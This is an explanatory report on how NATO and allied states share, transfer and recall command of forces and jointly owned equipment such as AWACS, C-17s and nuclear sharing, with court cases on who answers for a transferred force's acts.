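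NATO announced another reduction of KFOR through its military headquarters in June 2026, and SACEUR said calmer conditions provided an opportunity to adjust the force's size. According to *NATO weighs options to defend Europe as US plans to cut forces* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, Italy then had 907 troops in KFOR and the United States had 590. Troop numbers are only a rough guide to what KFOR would lose if a contingent left. The American contingent also had Black Hawk helicopters, which infantry from another country could not replace.

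### The American reductions of 2026

The United States made a much larger withdrawal that year, from forces it had promised under the NATO Force Model but not transferred. The model covers the first 180 days of a major crisis (Stars and Stripes, 2026). On 22 May, a Pentagon official told allies in Brussels that the American share would shrink.

Washington did not publish a full list. Grosswald's *United States Quantifies the Forces It Will Withdraw From NATO's Force Model* relayed figures that two European officials had given the *New York Times*:

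| Forces offered to NATO | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | About 150 | About 100 |
| Maritime patrol aircraft | 26 | 15 |
| Aerial tankers | 8 | 0 |

According to the NATO official quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, the cuts also included an aircraft carrier strike group and some submarines, but American space systems that help with targeting would remain available.

The allies knew well in advance that cuts were coming, but had much less notice of what they would be. Secretary General Mark Rutte said talks on the American contribution had gone on for over a year, according to DW. After the notice of 22 May, Washington wanted to know how allies would fill the gaps by the NATO summit on 7 and 8 July, less than seven weeks later. Officials were still working out when the American forces would leave the pool and when others would replace them.

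General Grynkewich had to deal with the cuts both as the American commander in Europe and as SACEUR. He said his American and Allied headquarters had coordinated the change for several months, according to Mediafax's *SUA notifică NATO că își schimbă contribuția în Alianța Nord Atlantică* (2026). As the American commander, he defended it by criticising an "unhealthy co-dependence" on US forces, according to The Sentinel's *US to 'rightsize' NATO force contributions, says US European Command*. As SACEUR, he then asked other members for aircraft and ships, and considered alternative plans for defending Europe.

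A spokesman for his NATO headquarters said that nations "just need to assign the capabilities they have" (Siebold, 2026, *US tells Europe, Canada to boost NATO air and naval forces*). That may be true of some fighters and warships, but it is less convincing for tanker aircraft, which Europe is short of. A fighter that cannot refuel in the air can reach fewer targets and stay over them for less time, so losing eight tankers also reduces what the remaining aircraft can do.

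None of this required the United States to recall anyone, because the forces were still under American command. Withdrawing an offer of forces is legally easier than recalling deployed ones, and it avoids the pictures of departing soldiers that embarrassed Spain. But it can do more damage, because planners may have built the defence of a whole region around the offered forces.

The number of American troops stationed in Europe is a separate matter. In November, The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that Washington was likely to withdraw about 5,000 of roughly 80,000 troops, after allies had feared a cut of up to 25,000. Its sources said the United States had viewed higher European defence spending favourably. The possibility of withdrawal thus gave Washington influence over its allies' budgets.

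### What makes recall credible

A government's right to recall a force is useful only if the government can get the troops to leave. Three ordinary features of military life make this possible.

Contingents serve as separate units. The Spanish battalion in Kosovo, for example, had its own officers and equipment and could leave together. Recall is slower when a commander with OPCOM has spread a brigade's companies among other formations, because someone has to replace each company before it can leave.

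Nations also pay and supply their own troops, so an Allied commander cannot keep a battalion in place by withholding its wages, and a government can stop supporting a deployment it no longer wants. Small contingents are less free to leave if they depend on an ally's aircraft to bring them home.

Officers ultimately obey their own governments. As SACEUR, Clark outranked Jackson, but Britain controlled Jackson's career and could discipline him. Jackson could therefore refuse Clark's order and keep his command, as long as the British government agreed.

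Recalling forces achieves less when one of these features is missing. In 2011, Germany could withdraw its crew members from NATO's AWACS surveillance aircraft but not the aircraft themselves, which members own together. States that built an AI together would need substitutes for all three features.

### South Korea's long wait

South Korea has spent decades trying to recover wartime control of its forces, even though it has separate units, its own defence budget and officers loyal to Seoul. It is not in NATO, and its arrangement is with one much stronger ally. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry holds 1st evaluation meeting on wartime OPCON transition* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026) describe the main steps.

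| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1950 | South Korea gave operational control of its forces to the American-led United Nations Command during the Korean War |
| 1978 | Control moved to a new Combined Forces Command under an American general |
| 1994 | South Korea recovered control in peacetime |
| 2007 | The allies planned to replace the combined command with a Korean-led command and a supporting American one |
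| 2014 | They replaced a fixed date for the wartime handover with conditions |
| 2018 | They decided to keep the combined command, with a Korean general in charge and an American deputy |

"Wartime operational control" is the authority to direct the forces that South Korea and the United States assign to their combined command in a war. President Lee Jae Myung said it made no sense that the armed forces were not under his defence minister, according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to set OPCON transfer timeline at October security talks* (2026). Lee overstates the loss, since Korean commanders already control the forces in peacetime and the combined commander takes direction from both governments in war. But that commander is an American general who would decide how to use Korean divisions on Korean soil, and a South Korean president has good reason to want that changed.

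The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* (2026) lists three conditions for the handover:

- South Korea has the military capabilities to lead the combined defence.
- The allies can counter North Korea's nuclear and missile threats.
- The security environment is suitable for a stable transfer.

South Korea can work towards the first condition by buying equipment and training its staff. It has much less influence over the other two, because North Korea can keep improving its weapons. General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, suggested in October 2026 that those improvements might require the allies to reassess standards they had thought sufficient. Seoul objected, and Defence Minister Kang Shin-chul insisted that the three conditions remained the basic framework.

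The allies are also testing the future Korean-led headquarters in three stages. They finished the first in 2019. They completed an assessment for the second during their August 2026 exercise, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (2026), but by early December they had not certified the result or agreed on a target year.

Kang had hoped to settle both matters by the end of 2026, at the annual meeting of the two defence ministers. The meeting slipped from October to November, then to December, then to early 2027, as The Korea Times' *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026) reported. Officials blamed scheduling. In their October talks, the ministers promised a "timely" transfer, whereas earlier statements had promised to "expedite" it, as The Korea Times' *Korea seeks 'top-down' approach with US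 for breakthrough in OPCON transfer* (2026) noted. The South Korean ministry denied that the new word meant a delay.

Seoul wants the handover by 2028 and Washington favours the first quarter of 2029. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so even a short delay could leave the decision to his successor. Joseph Yun, a former acting US ambassador in Seoul, said in The Korea Times' *OPCON transfer unlikely during Trump's term, ex-US diplomat says* (2026) that there was no consensus in Washington that the conditions were ready, and that they were "never going to be ready". He also thought South Korea could not recover control without weakening the alliance.

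There is a reasonable case for conditions, since a headquarters that has not proved it can run a war should not take over because a president's term is ending. Brunson told the Senate in April that political expediency must not outpace the conditions. But the country holding the authority helps to judge when it must give the authority back. A NATO member that writes an end date into its transfer avoids this problem, because the authority lapses without anyone certifying that the member is ready.

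Under the current plan, Americans would serve under a Korean general, which observers told The Korea Times would be unprecedented in the alliance and cause discomfort in Washington. On 2 December 2026, the newspaper reported early exchanges about two parallel commands, much as the allies had planned in 2007. Each country would then control its own troops, but without a single commander, the two headquarters would have to coordinate during a war that might begin with little warning.

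According to The Korea Times' *President reaffirms push to reclaim wartime OPCON from US* (2026), President Lee was still promising on 29 November to "reclaim" wartime control early, and he chose that word because the authority had originally been South Korea's. In October Kim Byung-joo, a member of his party, had urged the government to declare that it would exercise control independently if the talks failed. Kang would not endorse the idea. Korean officers would probably obey such a declaration, but it would not give Seoul command of the American aircraft, intelligence and reinforcements its defence relies on.

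## Commanding equipment that members own together

Britain could keep its troops out of Clark's plan, and Spain could bring a battalion home, because each force belonged to one country. But NATO members also own some equipment together. If a government objects to a shared aircraft's mission, it has no unit of its own to recall. Members have settled who commands such equipment in several ways, though they gave up on a shared nuclear fleet before building any ships.

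### The AWACS fleet

NATO's best-known shared aircraft are its 14 AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) planes, which are modified Boeing 707s with a large radar dome on top. Their crews can detect a low-flying aircraft 400 kilometres away and direct Allied fighters towards it. According to NATO's *AWACS*, 16 members take full part in the programme and have together spent or committed about $13 billion. NATO itself owns the planes, but they are registered in Luxembourg because an aircraft needs a nationality.

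Different bodies control the money and the missions. A board with one director from each participating country oversees contracts, upgrades and upkeep. Allied Air Command at Ramstein directs the flights on SACEUR's behalf, according to NAPMO's *NATO Airborne Early Warning and Control Programme* (2021), a booklet from the organisation that members set up to manage the fleet. According to NATO's web page, the programme's management agency instructs missions, but the same page has the force's commander reporting to SACEUR, so the booklet is probably right. A member that wants a radar picture of its own border therefore has to persuade SACEUR's staff that its request matters more than the others.

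Each AWACS aircraft carries about 15 people, and the squadrons draw their crews from 19 countries. A NATO member can block a new AWACS operation, as it can any other NATO operation, but once the operation is approved it can withhold only its own crew members. Germany, which supplies more crew members than most countries, has done this.

### German crews over Turkey, 2003

Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Turkey asked its allies for help against a possible Iraqi attack. France, Germany and Belgium held up the planning because they thought it would imply that war was inevitable. The other members moved the question to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat and so could not veto it. Germany and Belgium then agreed to the planning.

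The committee authorised the operation on 19 February. AWACS aircraft flew 105 missions over Turkey between 26 February and 17 April. Germans flew on every mission and made up about a third of the crews, which would be five people in a crew of today's size.

Chancellor Schröder told the Bundestag that the flights were routine and defensive and needed no vote. The Free Democrats, by then in opposition, proposed a resolution calling for one, lost by 303 votes to 274, and went to court. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* that the government should have obtained parliament's approval.

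The government had argued that German soldiers were not using force. The judges looked instead at what the crews would have done if Iraq had attacked. The crews would have passed radar data to Patriot missile batteries and could have directed fighters to their targets. From 20 March, the rules of engagement let Allied forces attack aircraft that entered Turkish airspace with clearly hostile intent. By then, NATO had made all the basic decisions about using force, and whether Germans took part in combat depended only on what Iraq did. The judges considered it irrelevant whether the order to fire would have come from the ground or from the aircraft.

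Schröder's government had promised to take the Germans off the aircraft if Turkey entered the war. Lieutenant General Johann-Georg Dora, who had commanded the AWACS unit at the time, testified that this was impossible in practice because Germany supplied so much of the crew that NATO would have had to end the whole operation without them. The judges cited his testimony to show why parliament had to vote first. A later vote to recall the soldiers would have come too late to keep Germany out of the fighting, and might have left Turkey without its radar cover.

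### German crews leave the Mediterranean, 2011

In March 2011, Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya, and decided to keep its soldiers out of the operation. SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011) reported that the government took back command of two frigates and two other ships, with 550 personnel, and withdrew 60 to 70 people from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean.

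The ships left NATO command with their crews, but the AWACS aircraft stayed, and other countries' crews used them to direct Allied fighters, tankers and drones over Libya.

To make up for the withdrawal, Germany offered crews for AWACS flights over Afghanistan. On 25 March, the Bundestag approved up to 300 personnel by 407 votes to 113, according to DW's *Troop boost* (2011). *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag* (2011) explains that the government had not sought a mandate for these flights in December because NATO had said it could manage without Germans, but that Libya had "changed the entire situation".

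Dora's testimony looks too sweeping in light of the 2011 withdrawal, but he was describing a larger one, in which Germany left the AWACS force during an operation that needed aircraft in the air day and night. In 2011, Germany left one operation but helped with another, which let NATO move other crews to the Mediterranean. NATO would have found it harder to fill the gap if those Germans had gone home. Germany's withdrawal was also incomplete, because some German officers stayed in the NATO headquarters running the campaign, which caused a dispute in Berlin that summer.

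A government can also leave the programme. Canada, a founding member, announced in 2011 that it would leave to save money, and its personnel left Geilenkirchen in 2014. The aircraft stayed with the remaining members, who had to cover Canada's share of the costs. Canada later resumed paying towards the running costs.

### Replacing the aircraft

The present aircraft, which NATO calls E-3As, should fly until 2035 after a final $1 billion upgrade. In 2023, NATO chose six Boeing E-7s to replace them. Jennings reported in *NATO abandons E-7 acquisition as 'strategic and financial basis has disappeared'* that the Netherlands announced in November 2025 that the partners had dropped the plan because it had lost its "strategic and financial basis". The US Air Force had scaled back its own E-7 programme.

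On 7 July 2026, at the NATO summit in Ankara, 11 members (listed in NATO 2026) announced that they planned to jointly buy up to ten Swedish-made Saab GlobalEye aircraft to replace part of the fleet. Saab said at the time that nobody had yet signed a contract or placed an order, according to Air Data News' *NATO selects Saab GlobalEye to replace E-3 AWACS fleet*.

The owners will change considerably if the purchase goes ahead. Only seven of the present programme's 16 full members are among the buyers: Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Romania. Canada, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden are joining them. The United States, Italy, Poland and Turkey are among the nine members that are not buying. An American and a German general now take turns commanding the AWACS force. The United States would have a weaker claim to that post in a fleet it had not helped to buy, though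 SACEUR could still direct the flights.

### Three transport aircraft and 3,165 hours

Twelve countries share three Boeing C-17 transport aircraft at Pápa in Hungary under the Strategic Airlift Capability programme. They founded it in 2008, before two of them, Finland and Sweden, joined NATO. It operates outside NATO's military command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *12 nations activate groundbreaking Heavy Airlift Wing*, so SACEUR does not assign its missions.

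Members divide the flying time instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Team Airlift* compared the arrangement to a time-share in a business jet. Each country bought a number of hours a year and supplies staff roughly in proportion.

| Country | Hours a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 | 31.6% |
| Sweden | 550 | 17.4% |
| Netherlands | 500 | 15.8% |
| Norway | 400 | 12.6% |
| Romania | 200 | 6.3% |
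| Poland | 150 | 4.7% |
| Finland | 100 | 3.2% |
| Bulgaria | 65 | 2.1% |
| Slovenia | 60 | 1.9% |
| Hungary | 50 | 1.6% |
| Estonia | 45 | 1.4% |
| Lithuania | 45 | 1.4% |

These are the shares from the programme's early years. The trade publication Defence and Security lists 500 hours for Norway, but the shares add up to the programme's total of 3,165 only if Norway has 400.

A member can spend its hours without consulting the others. In 2022, for example, the wing flew Romanian firefighters to France to help with wildfires. Suppose that Romania had all 200 of its hours left:

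1. Romania asks the wing at Pápa for an aircraft and gives the dates, the load and the destination.
2. The wing's planners look for a free aircraft and crew. The other 11 governments do not vote.
3. The aircraft flies from Pápa to Bucharest, on to Bordeaux and back to Pápa, which takes about six hours.
4. It makes a similar trip to bring the firefighters home. Romania has now spent 12 hours and has 188 left.

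Estonia's annual flight hours would cover only three such missions, with nine hours left over. Small members can use fewer of their hours by sharing a flight. *Heavy Airlift Wing C-17s reach 12,000 flight hours* (Tuokko, 2013) describes a mission in November 2013 on which Finland, Sweden and Norway did this.

Romania might still have had to wait, because three aircraft cannot serve everyone on the same day. The wing gives the highest priority to national support for EU, NATO and UN operations, so firefighters might have to wait behind a load of ammunition for a NATO battlegroup. The crews could also be an obstacle, because they come from all 12 countries and each government keeps full command of its own people. A government that disliked a mission could order its people not to fly. The wing would then need a replacement crew, but the objecting government would have no say over the requesting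 country's flying hours.

Hungary has more influence than its 50 hours alone would give it. It hosts the base, and NATO's *Strategic airlift* notes that Hungary registered the aircraft under its own insignia. If one of them flew weapons to a war that Hungary opposed, the plane would arrive with Hungarian markings. Hungary could also close the runway, though that would break its commitments to 11 partners and make them look for another base.

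The members committed for at least 30 years, according to UK Defence Journal. All 12 founders were still taking part in 2024, so the process for leaving is untested. A country that lost interest could stop using its hours or offer them to others, but it could not physically withdraw a 6 per cent share of three aircraft.

Six European countries use a similar arrangement for a fleet of tanker and transport aircraft, even though NATO owns the fleet. Belgium added 1,000 flying hours to its share in 2023, and the partners ordered a tenth aircraft. By contrast, a member of the AWACS programme could not simply buy more flights over its own territory.

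### Drones that collect for everyone

NATO also owns five large surveillance drones under its Alliance Ground Surveillance (AGS) programme. The drones, RQ-4D Phoenixes, fly from Sigonella in Sicily and use radar to track vehicles and ships over a wide area. Fifteen members bought the system, and the force reached initial operational capability in 2021.

SACEUR's command assigns the drones' flights, as it does for AWACS. The main difference from AWACS is that all the members benefit from the drones, including those that did not buy them. Analysts at Sigonella turn the radar data into reports for Allied commanders and governments. The members also agreed to share the running costs, though France and Britain could meet part of their obligation by offering surveillance from their own aircraft.

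A member can oppose an AGS mission in NATO's decision-making bodies, or withhold its own pilots and analysts. A country beneath the route can refuse to let the drone cross its airspace. Italy has extra control because it hosts the base, and its military authority certified the drones as safe to fly. But once the drone has sent its data to the Alliance, a member cannot easily stop a particular ally from using it. Members worried about how others will use the data have to settle that before the flight.

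Several governments left before the purchase, including Denmark, which withdrew in 2010 and later returned, and Canada, which withdrew in 2011. NATO had planned to buy eight drones but ordered five. Leaving before the purchase costs a government little, but the others have to pay more or accept a smaller fleet. A government that left now would not take any drones with it.

Janes (2026) reported that NATO has since decided to add another drone, the MQ-4C Triton, to its shared surveillance fleet. NATO also plans to connect NATO-owned, multinational and national systems in a single surveillance network. A commander using that network could combine data from two aircraft, one that he can task himself and one that he has to request from a government.

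### The Multilateral Force

The most ambitious proposal for shared equipment was the Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that the United States first suggested in 1960. In its best-known form, 25 surface ships would each have carried eight Polaris missiles. The participating countries would have owned the ships and missiles together. Each ship would have had a crew from at least three countries, so that no government could withdraw a ship and turn it into a national nuclear force.

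The United States was again trying to solve a problem with West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons but faced Soviet missiles and depended on an American President to respond. A share in a joint fleet might give West Germany enough influence that it would not want nuclear weapons of its own. It was prepared to pay about as much as the United States.

From 1964 to 1965, sailors from seven countries served together on an American destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, and showed that a mixed crew could work. The ship operated normally despite differences in language, pay and food. The trial did not address the harder question of who could order a nuclear launch.

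The governments discussed several voting rules:

| Rule for launching | Who could stop a launch | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Every participant agrees | Any participant | The smallest member could disable the fleet in a crisis |
| A majority agrees, perhaps weighted by contribution, and the United States must be part of it | The United States, or enough of the others | A member could find itself in a nuclear war it had voted against |
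| A majority agrees, with no American veto | Enough of the participants | The United States would lose control of its warheads |

American officials began with something close to the first rule, but German officials disliked giving every small country a veto and preferred some form of majority vote. Washington suggested it might give up its veto if Europe united politically. Congress would have had to change the law that kept American warheads under American control, though, and there was little sign that it would.

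With an American veto, the fleet would have added little to what the allies already had. If the Soviet Union had attacked West Germany and the President had not wanted to use nuclear weapons, Germany could not have launched the joint missiles. If he had wanted to use them, Germany, which would have helped pay for the fleet, might have blocked its 200 missiles, but the United States could still have used the thousands of weapons it kept for itself.

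Supporters replied at the time that taking part would still have given Germany a place in planning and targeting. This was a fair point, but the allies could arrange consultation without building 25 ships.

Britain was never enthusiastic, and in December 1964 Prime Minister Harold Wilson proposed a different force, to which Britain would contribute bombers and submarines. The United States, Britain and, if it joined, France would each have had a veto, and the other participants could have had one too, individually or as a group. France wanted no part in either scheme. The Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons, and the dispute was becoming an obstacle to a treaty against their spread.

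President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies that same month, and the proposal faded over the next two years. The governments never agreed on a charter or settled what a departing member would get back. In 1966, NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy without owning weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then barred nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, which would make a jointly owned nuclear fleet very hard to revive.

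The political quarrels probably decided the outcome, and a better voting rule would not have won over France or Moscow. But voting was still a real problem, because the United States would not give up its veto, which removed much of the reason for anyone else to join.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

NATO kept an older arrangement, nuclear sharing, in which one country owns the weapons and others provide the aircraft to carry them. The United States stores B61 bombs in Europe, about a hundred by outside estimates. Governments do not publish the number or confirm every location, but researchers generally list bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Some host countries train their own pilots to drop the bombs.

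In peacetime, American troops guard the bombs in underground vaults, and the weapons have locks that need a code. Using one on an allied aircraft would take several decisions:

1. The Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, gives political approval.
2. The American President authorises the use of the weapon. Under NATO's stated procedure, the British Prime Minister also gives authorisation.
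3. American personnel release the bomb and provide the code.
4. The host government orders its pilot to fly the mission.

The President can stop the mission at the second step and the host government at the fourth. A host's refusal covers only its own aircraft and crew, much like a red card in an air operations centre, so the President could still turn to American aircraft or missiles elsewhere. The Planning Group's approval is a political commitment. The locks, which are there to prevent an ally from acting without the President, would not prevent a President from acting without that approval.

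American custody was once weaker. In late 1960, members of Congress and a weapons scientist, Harold Agnew, visited bases in Europe and found allied fighters on alert with American bombs attached. At one base, a single American sentry with a rifle stood guard. Formally, the United States had custody, but the sentry could hardly have stopped the pilots from taking off. President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in 1962.

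The host country still controls the ground around the vaults. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. American bombs were reportedly stored there. The locks would probably have kept anyone from using the bombs, but moving them out would have required Turkish cooperation or a very dangerous operation.

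Leaving nuclear sharing is simpler than leaving the other programmes because the parties always kept their property separate. Canada ended its nuclear role in 1984, and the United States removed its last bombs from Greece in 2001. In each case, the Americans kept the weapons and the ally kept its aircraft.

### Collective tasking, divided hours and custody by one state

The Multilateral Force, which was never built, would have combined joint ownership with a launch vote. In the four arrangements that were built, members task AWACS and AGS collectively, divide the C-17s' flying hours among themselves, and leave the bombs in one state's custody.

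| Equipment | Owner | Who assigns tasks | Who can block a use | What happens on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWACS | NATO, for the participating members | SACEUR, through Allied Air Command | Any member before an operation starts, then each for its own crew | The crew and money go, the aircraft stay |
| C-17s | The 12 programme members together | Each member, within its hours | Each for its own crew, and Hungary as host | Untested |
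| AGS drones | NATO | SACEUR, through Allied Air Command | Any member before an operation starts, then each for its own staff, and Italy as host | The staff and money go, the drones stay |
| Multilateral Force (never built) | The participants together | The participants, by vote | The United States, and others depending on the rule | Governments never settled this |
| Nuclear sharing | The United States owns the bombs, allies own their aircraft | NATO plans the missions, the President authorises use | The United States, and each host for its own aircraft | Each side keeps its own property |

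Ownership alone does not settle who decides how equipment is used. NATO owns both the AWACS aircraft and the European tankers, but SACEUR assigns the AWACS aircraft, while the members divide the tankers' flying hours among themselves.

Collective tasking gives a commander the most useful force. SACEUR can move every available AWACS aircraft to the Black Sea in a crisis without working out whose flying hours he is using. However, a member may help pay for an operation it opposes, as Germany did over Libya, and can remove only its own people. Collective tasking suits equipment that produces something every member needs, such as a radar picture, and members that mostly agree on what to watch.

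Dividing the hours avoids most arguments, because Romania does not need Sweden's approval to move firefighters. It works for transport because one member's flight usually does little harm to the others beyond delaying them. It would work badly for weapons, because if 12 countries divided a nuclear fleet by the hour, any one could start a war during its turn, and the other 11 would suffer the retaliation. Even with cargo aircraft, the members rely on one another not to carry anything that would cause trouble for them all.

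Custody by one state gives the clearest final decision and the easiest exit, which helps to explain why nuclear sharing lasted and the Multilateral Force did not. But the allies depend on the custodian's judgement. They can refuse to take part, and they can argue in the Planning Group, but they cannot use the bombs if the President says no. They accept this partly because the United States built and paid for the bombs. States that had all paid for the same equipment would have less reason to let one of them have sole custody of it.

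## Deciding who answers for what a transferred force does

If a battalion under purely British command shells the wrong house, the survivors can sue Britain. If the battalion is under NATO's operational control, Britain can argue that NATO gave the order, and NATO can argue that British officers carried it out.

Both replies are partly true because of the way an Allied order reaches a soldier. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, described the steps in an opinion on Kosovo that the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007). A NATO commander gives an operational order to the commander of a national unit, who implements it on his own national authority. In principle, the NATO commander cannot give orders to individual soldiers. Most acts of a transferred force therefore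 involve a decision in each chain of command, and a court has to decide whose act each act was, which lawyers call attribution.

### Article 7 and effective control

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the UN General Assembly, completed articles on the responsibility of international organisations in 2011. Under Article 7, when a government places a state organ, such as a battalion, at an organisation's disposal, the organ's conduct counts as the organisation's act "if the organization exercises effective control over that conduct".

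The Commission's commentary in the United Nations' *Responsibility of international organizations* limits Article 7 to organs that still act partly for their own state. If a state lends an officer completely, only the receiving organisation answers for what the officer does. Peacekeeping contingents fall under Article 7 because their governments keep powers of discipline and criminal prosecution.

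Control here means factual control over the particular act, whatever the command documents provide. The Commission gave two examples:

- In Somalia in the early 1990s, several national contingents kept asking their capitals for orders before carrying out those of the UN force commander. The Commission thought it would be difficult to attribute such conduct to the UN.
- In April 1994, the commander of the Belgian peacekeepers in Rwanda abandoned a camp in Kigali where refugees had gathered. A Brussels court held in 2010 that he had taken the decision under Belgian authority, not the UN's.

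A state and an organisation can agree in advance who will pay. Under the UN's model agreement with contributing states, the UN compensates third parties for harm and can recover the money from a government whose personnel caused it through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the agreement binds only the UN and the contributing state, so an injured person can still pursue whoever is responsible under the general rules.

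The Commission also accepted that one act can be attributed to both a state and an organisation, although it expected this to be uncommon. *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), a version of the commentary, sets out its reasoning. Under Article 8, an organisation also answers for organs and agents that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, if they were acting in an official capacity and within the organisation's functions.

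The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in December 2011, and the International Law Commission left the possibility of a convention for later. Courts have nevertheless relied on Article 7, even in its draft form. Its main weakness is that people can dispute whether a power nobody used counts as "effective control". For example, a government with a red card could have stopped an order but may never have known about the order.

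### Behrami and Saramati: ultimate authority

On 11 March 2000, eight boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica, in Kosovo, found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's 1999 air campaign. One boy threw a bomb in the air and it exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother. French troops in KFOR, the NATO-led force, were responsible for the sector. A French officer accepted that KFOR had known about the bombs for months but had not made them a high priority.

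The boys' father complained to France, whose claims office replied that mine clearance had been the UN's job since July 1999. The UN later told the European Court of Human Rights that its mine clearance centre had taken no action because KFOR had not told it where the bombs were.

The Court heard the family's case with that of Ruzhdi Saramati, whom UN police arrested in July 2001 on the orders of KFOR's Norwegian commander. KFOR held him for about six months, although Kosovo's Supreme Court had released him in June. A French general took over command in October, so Saramati brought his case against both France and Norway.

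For the detention, the judges asked whether the UN Security Council had "retained ultimate authority and control so that operational command only was delegated". They found that it had, because it explicitly authorised KFOR, defined its mandate and required reports. A single permanent member could have vetoed an end to the mandate, but the judges did not think this was enough to change the answer. They also found no evidence that any government had interfered in the detention, and concluded that NATO's operational command was effective. They considered mine clearance simpler, because the UN's own administration in Kosovo had the mandate to supervise it.

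The Court attributed both the detention and the failure to clear the bombs to the UN. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court declared the cases inadmissible without deciding whether anyone had violated the applicants' rights.

The Commission objected that ultimate control "hardly implies a role in the act in question" and that operational control would seem more significant. In 2008, the UN Secretary-General also limited the organisation's responsibility to the extent of its effective operational control. The Court had a practical reason for its approach. The UN has no army and depends on governments that volunteer troops, and the judges feared that reviewing those troops' conduct would interfere with UN missions. But their test made the UN responsible, and the Behrami family could not bring a case against the UN before the Court.

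The effective control test might not have helped Saramati much. It would have made NATO responsible on the Court's findings, and NATO is not a party to the Convention either. The Behramis would have had a better case against France, because French troops may have known where the bombs were and left them unmarked.

### Al-Jedda: a British prison in Basra

British forces held Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, in Basra for more than three years from 2004 without charging him. Britain argued that the detention was attributable to the UN because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force in Iraq.

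The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that argument in December 2007, with one of the five judges dissenting. Both sides had accepted effective control as the governing principle. Lord Bingham thought nobody could realistically say that American and British forces were under the UN's effective command.

When the case reached Strasbourg in 2011, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. British forces alone ran the prison, and the Court unanimously attributed the detention to Britain and found that it had violated Al-Jedda's right to liberty. The judges also reasoned that the UN's authorisation had not ended the contributing states' responsibility for their soldiers. Many lawyers read that as leaving room for a state and an organisation to answer for the same act.

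Critics mainly object that the Court avoided choosing between the two tests. It distinguished Iraq from Kosovo partly because American and British troops had invaded Iraq before the Security Council authorised the multinational force, whereas KFOR entered Kosovo under a UN resolution. That difference is real but is little evidence of who controlled a particular prison cell. A government defending a detention by a force like KFOR could still cite the 2007 decision.

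### Srebrenica: what the Dutch could have prevented

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that a Dutch battalion was supposed to protect as part of a UN force. They murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Thousands of people had fled to the battalion's compound, and the Dutch made most of them leave. Those forced out included Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who worked for the battalion, and the father and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter. All three were killed.

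Their relatives sued the Netherlands. In 2008, the District Court of The Hague attributed the battalion's conduct to the UN. It would have considered attributing the conduct to the Netherlands if the Dutch government had told the battalion to ignore UN orders, but it found too little evidence of that.

The Court of Appeal reversed the result in 2011. By the time the men had to leave, the UN mission in Srebrenica had failed, and Dutch generals had joined the UN commander in deciding how to evacuate the battalion and the refugees. The judges applied the test of effective control and held that the Netherlands could have prevented the men's removal. According to the Commission's notes in *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali*, this gave effective control "a wide meaning".

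The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in September 2013. It held that the Netherlands had effective control over the battalion's conduct. The court also held that it did not need to decide whether the UN had control too, because both could be responsible. This mattered to the families because the UN has immunity from suit in Dutch courts.

The Dutch government had warned that such rulings would make states less willing to send peacekeepers. The Supreme Court refused to limit its review for that reason, since doing so would have left almost nobody to judge the troops' conduct. A stronger objection is that every government keeps full command and can order its soldiers to stop, so a court that treated this power to prevent as enough would hold the sending state responsible for nearly everything. In Srebrenica, however, Dutch authorities were also taking part in the evacuation, and Dutch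 officers were on the spot and knew that the men were in danger.

In a 2019 case about some 350 other men from the compound, the same court held the Netherlands responsible but limited its liability to 10 per cent of the families' losses. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if the Dutch had let them stay.

### Hanan: the duty to investigate

On 4 September 2009, a German colonel serving in ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had hijacked near Kunduz. American jets dropped the bombs, which killed Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established the total number of victims, according to Regulating for Globalization's *Hanan v Germany and the extraterritorial application of the ECHR* (2021), but Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*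 puts the number of civilians killed and injured at around a hundred.

German prosecutors closed their investigation without charging the colonel. Hanan argued before the European Court of Human Rights that they had not investigated effectively, and Germany replied that the case was outside the Court's jurisdiction.

In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights decided that it could hear the case because of a combination of "special features": Germany had exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops, international humanitarian law and German law both required it to investigate, and Afghan authorities were legally unable to start their own investigation. Hanan lost because the court found that Germany's investigation had been adequate.

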